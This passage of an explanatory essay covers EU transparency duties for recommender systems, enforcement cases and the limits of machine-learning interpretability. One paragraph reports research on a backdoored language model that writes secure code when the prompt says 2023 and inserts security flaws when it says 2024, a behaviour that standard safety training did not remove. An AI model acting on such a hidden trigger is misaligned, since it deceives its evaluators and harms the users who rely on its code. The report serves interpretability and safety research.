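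A platform can be more specific by grouping the actions by type. Suppose it takes a random sample of feeds, deletes every like from the users' histories and reruns the model, and on average one of the top ten posts changes. Deleting viewing times instead changes two posts, and deleting both changes seven. The combined effect is larger because people tend to like the videos they watch to the end, so either signal can partly replace the other. By leave-one-out attribution, viewing time is twice as important as likes. By Shapley values, which are 3 for likes and 4 for viewing time, it is a third more important. Both comparisons are accurate, and Article 27 doesn't specify which measure to use.

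The safest course would be to publish all three results, with the date and a description of the sample. But the results would still be averages, so a single statement in the terms and conditions can't be right for every reader. For example, deleting likes changes nothing for someone who never presses "like".

Article 27 also requires platforms to give the reasons for each signal's relative importance. A company can explain the weights in a value formula, because people there decided how much a reply should count compared with a like. For anything the model learned from the history, the reason is always that giving the signal this much influence made predictions more accurate on past data. Because that reason is the same for every signal, it doesn't help a user understand why viewing time matters more than likes.

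Even so, a rough ranking of factors can be more useful than a longer list. Before the DSA took effect, TikTok had listed interactions such as likes, comments and follows, together with details of the video and account settings. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, a Wall Street Journal test found that watch time mattered most. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that in November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, took the preliminary view that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' express choices to see less of something. If that is correct, TikTok could truthfully write, "How long you watch counts for more than pressing 'not interested'." An auditor could test that sentence, and a user could act on it by scrolling past unwanted videos sooner.

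### The right to an explanation of a decision

The GDPR goes further than the DSA for some decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

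In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that, despite the refusal, showed her credit was very good.

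An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. When the woman tried to enforce the ruling, another court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert answered that it should disclose at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

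The Court of Justice, by contrast, ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also rejected complexity as an excuse for not explaining.

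The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and understandable. This excludes a printout of two embeddings, and also a "because you like golf" label that doesn't match what the model used.

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation of a credit profile as sufficient, meaning information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is practical for a score with a few factors, such as age and address. It is much harder for a recommender that uses thousands of past actions, because a list of two dozen films to delete from a user's history can be faithful but is not concise.

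Companies can't refuse an explanation merely by calling their method a trade secret. If they believe the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, they must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure would suit recommenders, because a full explanation would involve other users' records.

### Is a recommendation a "decision"?

Refusing someone a phone contract clearly affects them, but most recommendations have no such clear effect. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed whether showing someone specific content through a recommender can be a decision under Article 22. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) states that this "cannot be excluded", notably when the consequences can be serious.

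That is a cautious position, and the courts may disagree with it. Recommending one golf video almost certainly wouldn't qualify. A system that determines who sees a job offer is more likely to qualify, because it can affect someone's income. A feed that keeps showing weight-loss videos to someone with an eating disorder is a harder case. Perhaps no single video has a serious effect, so a court would have to decide whether a long series of recommendations can count as one decision.

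If Article 22 did apply, the user could demand an individual explanation, which Article 27 of the DSA doesn't require. For the recommendation to be lawful, the platform would also need the user's explicit consent or one of the other two exceptions.

### Enforcement so far

None of the main cases has yet produced a final ruling on whether a platform's explanation of its recommender was true.

| Case | Main concern | Latest reported status |
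|---|---|---|
| X, decision of December 2025 | Deceptive design and outside scrutiny | Fined €120 million; appeal pending |
| X, investigation opened in January 2026 | Recommenders, Grok and the spread of harmful content | Still open in July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram, Irish investigation announced in May 2026 | User choice, with some questions about explanation | Under investigation |
| TikTok, findings of November 2026 | Effects on users' mental health | Preliminary; TikTok can respond |

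*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the first decision against X was also the first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid checkmarks deceived users, that its ad repository was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. The last two breaches concern the tools that outsiders need to check a platform, not the explanations it gives its users. *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (dawn.fi, 2026) reports that searching the repository could take up to 200 seconds and that the results came as separate spreadsheets.

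In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the repository and give eligible researchers free access to public data. The plan includes faster searches and filters for targeting criteria. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory body of national regulators, had judged the original plan "overall inadequate". X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then assess the changes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

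X is also challenging the decision in the EU's General Court. It accuses the Commission of an "incomplete and superficial investigation", in a statement quoted in TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

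The Irish investigation comes closest to testing an explanation, because it cites Article 27(1), which requires platforms to describe a recommender's main parameters. But most of the questions described in The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* are about users' choice of feed. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, is asking whether users can easily switch to a feed without profiling, and whether manipulative designs steer them away from it. Meta denies breaking the law. The EDPB wants platforms to present the two kinds of feed equally and to stop collecting data for profiling while someone uses the one without profiling.

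The TikTok case concerns the feed's effects on users. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness or body image leads to more of the same. The Commission believes that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce this risk. Possible changes include giving more weight to users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time as a signal. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

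### Explanation duties or audits of outcomes?

The best argument for giving explanations to individuals is the Court of Justice's, that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) instead puts most weight on what platforms disclose to oversight bodies, which can study risks across millions of users. *Karten auf den Tisch*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, also values the DSA chiefly for the insight it can give into what is happening on platforms. But it acknowledges that platforms' risk reports haven't been very informative, which makes it hard to judge whether the platforms' remedies suit the risks.

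Budzinski and Karg (2022) are more sceptical in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*. They object that the DSA relies mainly on transparency duties to deal with distorted competition and ideological bias, and conclude that these duties don't prevent the problems. A duty to explain can leave a harmful system unchanged. A platform could truthfully disclose that viewing time matters most and still recommend videos about sadness to people who watch them.

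The alternative is to set a limit on the outcome and check whether the platform meets it. Meta's US settlement over housing ads works this way. An outside firm can check for gaps in who sees the ads without knowing why the model selected anyone. A woman who would otherwise have missed a housing ad benefits even if nobody can explain the model's prediction about her.

But outcome audits need a measurable target. A gender gap of 10% is easy to define, but there is no agreed number of sad videos that makes a feed harmful, and the right number may differ between viewers. An outcome audit also doesn't show how to fix the problem. The Commission's suggestion that TikTok stop using viewing time depends on a claim about how the algorithm works. If that claim is wrong, the change might do little for users' mental health. Even a case about effects can therefore depend on a faithful explanation, although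 the regulator needs it more than the user does.

The DSA already provides a way to test such claims. Very large platforms must pay for an annual independent audit that covers Article 27, among other duties, and must give the auditors all relevant data. An auditor could run the deletion test on likes and viewing times and compare the results with the platform's statement of how important those signals are. Article 27 would be easier to enforce if platforms had to publish the test behind each such statement.

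## Is explaining a model's outputs the same as understanding its mechanism?

An auditor can measure how much likes and viewing times each affect the feed by deleting them from users' histories and rerunning the model. The auditor still won't know how the model turns those signals into a score.

### Two models that agree on every customer

Suppose an online shop is choosing between two models for recommending nappies. Model A recommends them to people who have bought baby products before. Model B recommends them to people in their thirties who browse after midnight, whatever they have bought. In the shop's logs, the customers who have bought baby products are exactly the ones in their thirties who browse after midnight, so both models recommend nappies to the same people.

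The label "because you seem to have a small child" is consistent with both models, and so is any formula fitted to the logged recommendations. But the models make different recommendations for two new customers. Only Model A shows nappies to a 65-year-old grandmother who sleeps at night and has bought baby shoes as a gift, and only Model B shows them to a childless 32-year-old nurse who shops after her night shifts.

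Simple algebra shows why the logs can't settle which model is right. Let p be 1 if a person has bought baby products and 0 if not, and let n be 1 if they are in their thirties and browse late. Consider every model of the form:

Score = u × p + v × n

In the logs p always equals n, so the score is (u + v) × p, and training can learn only the sum of u and v. If the right score for a buyer is 0.8, Model A has u = 0.8 and v = 0, Model B has u = 0 and v = 0.8, and a model with 0.4 for each fits the logs equally well.

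The random starting numbers then decide the outcome. Because p and n are always equal, each training step changes u and v by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at u = 0.5 and v = 0.1 ends at u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, while one that starts at u = 0.1 and v = 0.5 ends at u = 0.2 and v = 0.6. If the shop recommends nappies above a score of 0.5, the first run recommends them to the grandmother and the second to the nurse, although only their starting numbers differ.

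A real shop's logs would contain a few grandmothers and nurses, so the model would have some examples to learn from. But if such customers are rare, wrong predictions about them barely affect its average error.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe this as a general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning records of the same kind as the training data but not used in training.

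D'Amour and colleagues' closest parallel to the nappies comes from genetics. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts pressure inside the eye can use one variant from each cluster, and it hardly matters which. They built 1,000 such models using data from mostly British people. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but their results on non-British participants varied far more. The models' rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated, at 0.135.

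Another of their examples uses a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If β is 0.35 and D is 20, the rate is also 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. Early case counts don't show which of the two epidemics is under way, but infections peak at 23% of the population in the first and 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

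Large neural networks have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate on ordinary images, but they differed in how accurately they classified images unlike the training data. Biased data alone wouldn't explain these differences, because copies trained on the same data should then share the same faults.

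D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a model's dependence on the wrong cue. The shop would test its models on grandmothers and night-shift workers. The researchers also found that requiring a model to use the right cue doesn't have to reduce its ordinary accuracy. This fits the shop example, where Models A and B are equally accurate on the logs.

Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes a neural network that Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, trained to steer a Humvee in 1991. It drove well until it reached a bridge and swerved. The network had learned to steer by the grass on either side of the road, and the bridge had none. Pomerleau worked this out by testing how the network responded to many different images.

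### What would count as understanding?

An engineer could tell the nappy models apart in a similar way, without reading their parameters. If the engineer deleted the baby products from a saved history and reran each model, Model A's score would fall to 0 and Model B's would stay at 0.8. An explanation based on such a test is better than one that only matches the logs. How much understanding it gives depends on what the engineer means by "understanding".

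Understanding a model can mean being able to predict what it will do in new conditions. Rerunning the model with altered inputs makes this possible, but only for the alterations that someone thinks to try. Suppose a software update makes the shop record browsing times in another time zone. Model B would start recommending nappies to people who shop at teatime, and Model A wouldn't change. An engineer who had tested only changes to purchases would not have predicted this difference.

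Understanding can also mean knowing the internal steps. Output explanations can't establish these, because different steps can give the same output for every possible input. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) uses the example of a program that computes 7!, or 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One version keeps a running product, while another works its way down to 1 before multiplying, but both return 5,040. Attribution methods such as SHAP have the same limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that these methods identify which inputs matter, but not the computation that links those inputs to the output.

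The third meaning is being able to change the model's behaviour as intended, for example by stopping Model B from using browsing times while keeping its other recommendations as good. A counterfactual explanation can identify an input for a user to change, but not the parameters an engineer would need to change. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, mention two demanding tests of this kind: whether someone can repair a broken system, and whether they can replace one part with a substitute that does the same job.

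These abilities can exist separately. The shop could fix Model B by adding records of night-shift workers who don't buy nappies and retraining it, even if nobody knew its internal steps. Researchers can also detect from a model's internal numbers when a behaviour has been triggered, yet fail to remove that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The model would have looked harmless in any test dated 2023. Linear probes on those numbers could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but the standard safety training that researchers tried didn't remove the behaviour.

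### A short recipe and a long result

Some researchers suspect that nobody will ever be able to describe the internal steps of a large trained network in a form people can follow. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of parameters, which anyone with a copy can read, but nobody can explain how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

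Their argument depends on whether a skill can be compressed into a few rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Any short set of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve a player's game, which is why centuries of instruction books haven't captured the skill.

Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go, because much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that performs as well as a person has to store many such facts. At the time, researchers couldn't readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. People couldn't interpret the smaller networks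 either.

The argument applies at least as well to recommenders. No principle predicts that people who watch golf also watch cooking, and a large platform's model has to store patterns like this for billions of items. A description of the model's architecture, objective and learning rule may still fit on a few pages.

But Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about a complete description that could do the network's job. It doesn't rule out a short, accurate account of one part. If the shop's model covers a million products, a full description may be impractically long, but "it recommends nappies to people who have bought baby products" could still fully describe how the model recommends nappies. They also accept that a simplified description can help with practical predictions, but doubt that it could perform complex tasks by itself.

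### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording had earlier raised a different worry, that the usual methods of investigation can produce impressive results without leading to understanding. They tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare each finding with the truth. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

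The researchers first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Each transistor helps with simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need at that point and another didn't, so a researcher who concluded that some were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

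Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. One analysis picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip as a whole fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers through an arithmetic unit.

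A sparse unit that is active on horror films could be misleading in the same way, so a label needs more support than a correlation. Engineers do understand this chip, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding is impossible. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively and examined only the start of each game. They suggest that removing transistors while the chip repeated a single operation could have been more informative.

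### Algorithms recovered from trained networks

Researchers have since worked out how some small networks compute their answers. A common test is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task by giving them sums and answers, without a method. They found that the networks place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles using trigonometric identities such as:

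cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They confirmed this by examining the network's parameters and by removing parts of the computation. They also explained grokking, in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The general method had been developing gradually, and the network discarded its memorised answers only later.

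According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity usually falls during grokking, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that trained networks have compact descriptions. Unlike modular addition, though, shoppers' tastes may not follow a short rule that a network can discover. Lillicrap and Kording also expected people to be able to model simple domains, so the success with modular addition doesn't refute them.

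Even in clock arithmetic, networks can reach the same answers by different steps. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. Some networks used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used one they call the Pizza. The Pizza is easiest to picture on an ordinary clock face, where 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre, running from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

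The Pizza method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, while three circles together gave the right answer for 91%.

Both kinds of network arrange their embeddings in circles, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings could easily mistake a Pizza for a Clock. The two differ in how they score possible answers. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for only 75%.

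Whether the two methods count as different mechanisms depends partly on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions researchers have found. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces the circular embeddings from random starting numbers.

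### Tracing a language model's steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable replacement, with 30 million units, for part of the network and mapped how the active units influenced one another on a given prompt. The map includes steps between the input and the output, which an ordinary attribution leaves out.

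One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the map, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and these combined with units for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time. To test the map, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

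The swap gives much stronger evidence than Jonas and Kording got from removing transistors. Removing the Texas units could show only that they mattered, whereas the swap tested a specific claim about what they represented and how later steps used them. For this one prompt, the researchers knew some of the internal steps, predicted the effect of a new intervention and changed the answer as intended.

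The researchers report that their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even in those, the map captures a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain the attention weights, which it takes as given.

Labelling the units and sorting them into groups also took a lot of human work. Two papers from 2026, *ADAG* and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automate the labelling. That would make it easier to label so many units, but someone still has to check that the automatic labels are correct.

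A more basic problem is that several accounts of the internal steps can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible subnetwork. One had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute XOR, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues found many subnetworks that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted, and both got perfect scores.

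Looking inside a network can therefore leave the same kind of ambiguity as reading the shop's logs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Finding out which steps the network actually takes will require stricter tests.

### Not yet explained, too long to grasp, or impossible in principle

Knight's statement that no one really knows how the most advanced algorithms work could mean three things. The mildest is that nobody has explained them yet. This was true of modular addition in small transformers until researchers worked it out, and it may still be true of the model's behavior on the prompts where Lindsey and colleagues' method failed. Better tools could help, and the failures so far don't show that they won't.

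An explanation can also exist but be too long for a person to grasp. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski, quoted in Nautilus, says that understanding AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, would mean having some understanding of its 60 million parameters. Meta's main advertising model has trillions. Lillicrap and Kording's argument mostly supports this kind of limit. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research thinks explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems, since models can be useful even when explanations of them are wrong. A computer may also be able to check a claim about a description that is too long for any person to read.

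To show that an explanation is impossible in principle, you have to prove that no amount of time or intelligence would be enough. Such proofs exist for particular kinds of evidence. No one can tell from the shop's logs whether it uses Model A or Model B, because u and v affect the logs only through their sum. Similarly, the impossibility theorems for attribution show that no one can tell from some attributions how a model responds to a small change. But in both cases, someone with a saved copy of the model can get the answer by running it.

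Lillicrap and Kording offer no such proof for trained networks as a whole. They suggest that researchers might look for one, but also that understanding may come eventually, or that only superhuman minds will achieve it. Anyone who has a trained network's files can inspect all of its parameters and operations.

### Does it matter if nobody knows the mechanism?

The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi told Scientific American that scientists should worry less about black boxes, since they trust their own brains without knowing how brains work. He has a fair point about trust, but people have tested their brains in a huge range of situations. Model B also had a perfect record until the nurse opened the shop's website. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position on medical models, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it interferes with particular purposes,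 such as making sure a model works for new patients.

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, more than opacity, stops scientists from learning about the world from a neural network. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the patterns in a model to causes in the world. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the model can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It is often right, but it picks up on things like grooming, so it reveals little about the origins of sexual orientation.

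If the three models are equally opaque but we learn more from some than others, something other than opacity must explain the difference. The comparison is persuasive, but it shows only that the link matters, and opacity could matter too. Critics also reject her analogy with factorials. A scientist can ignore how a program computes 7! because a factorial has an exact definition, but nobody has a similar definition of what an image classifier computes. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, too many to list the right answer for each.

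The nappy example raises another difficulty for Sullivan. To find out whether the shop's model has learned something true about parents, a researcher has to know which cue the model uses, because that determines whether to study parents' purchases or their sleep. Sullivan does allow for some knowledge of this kind, such as which parts of an image a model relies on. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also accepts that models need more internal transparency when mistakes would be more serious.

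Her main argument is about using models to understand the world, and she agrees that opacity can prevent people from understanding the model itself. Rudin makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. Someone who asks why a recommender showed them nappies is asking about the model, so evidence about parents in general can't answer the question.

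The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. She objects that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technique achieves it. Researchers on a panel described in Nautilus each defined it differently, which supports her point. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and that there may be better ways to achieve that goal. The audits of Meta's housing ads are an example. Research on internal mechanisms is open to the same challenge. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that its assumed benefit to AI safety is largely untested.

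Going straight to the goal is difficult because people have to know what to measure. Nautilus describes how a team in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model produced readable rules, and one of these would have sent patients with asthma home. The hospital had always given these patients intensive care, so they rarely developed complications, and asthma looked like a sign of low risk in the data. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Testing them separately on asthma patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the hospital's records showed that these patients did well. Doctors spotted the danger because they could read the rule and knew why it was wrong.
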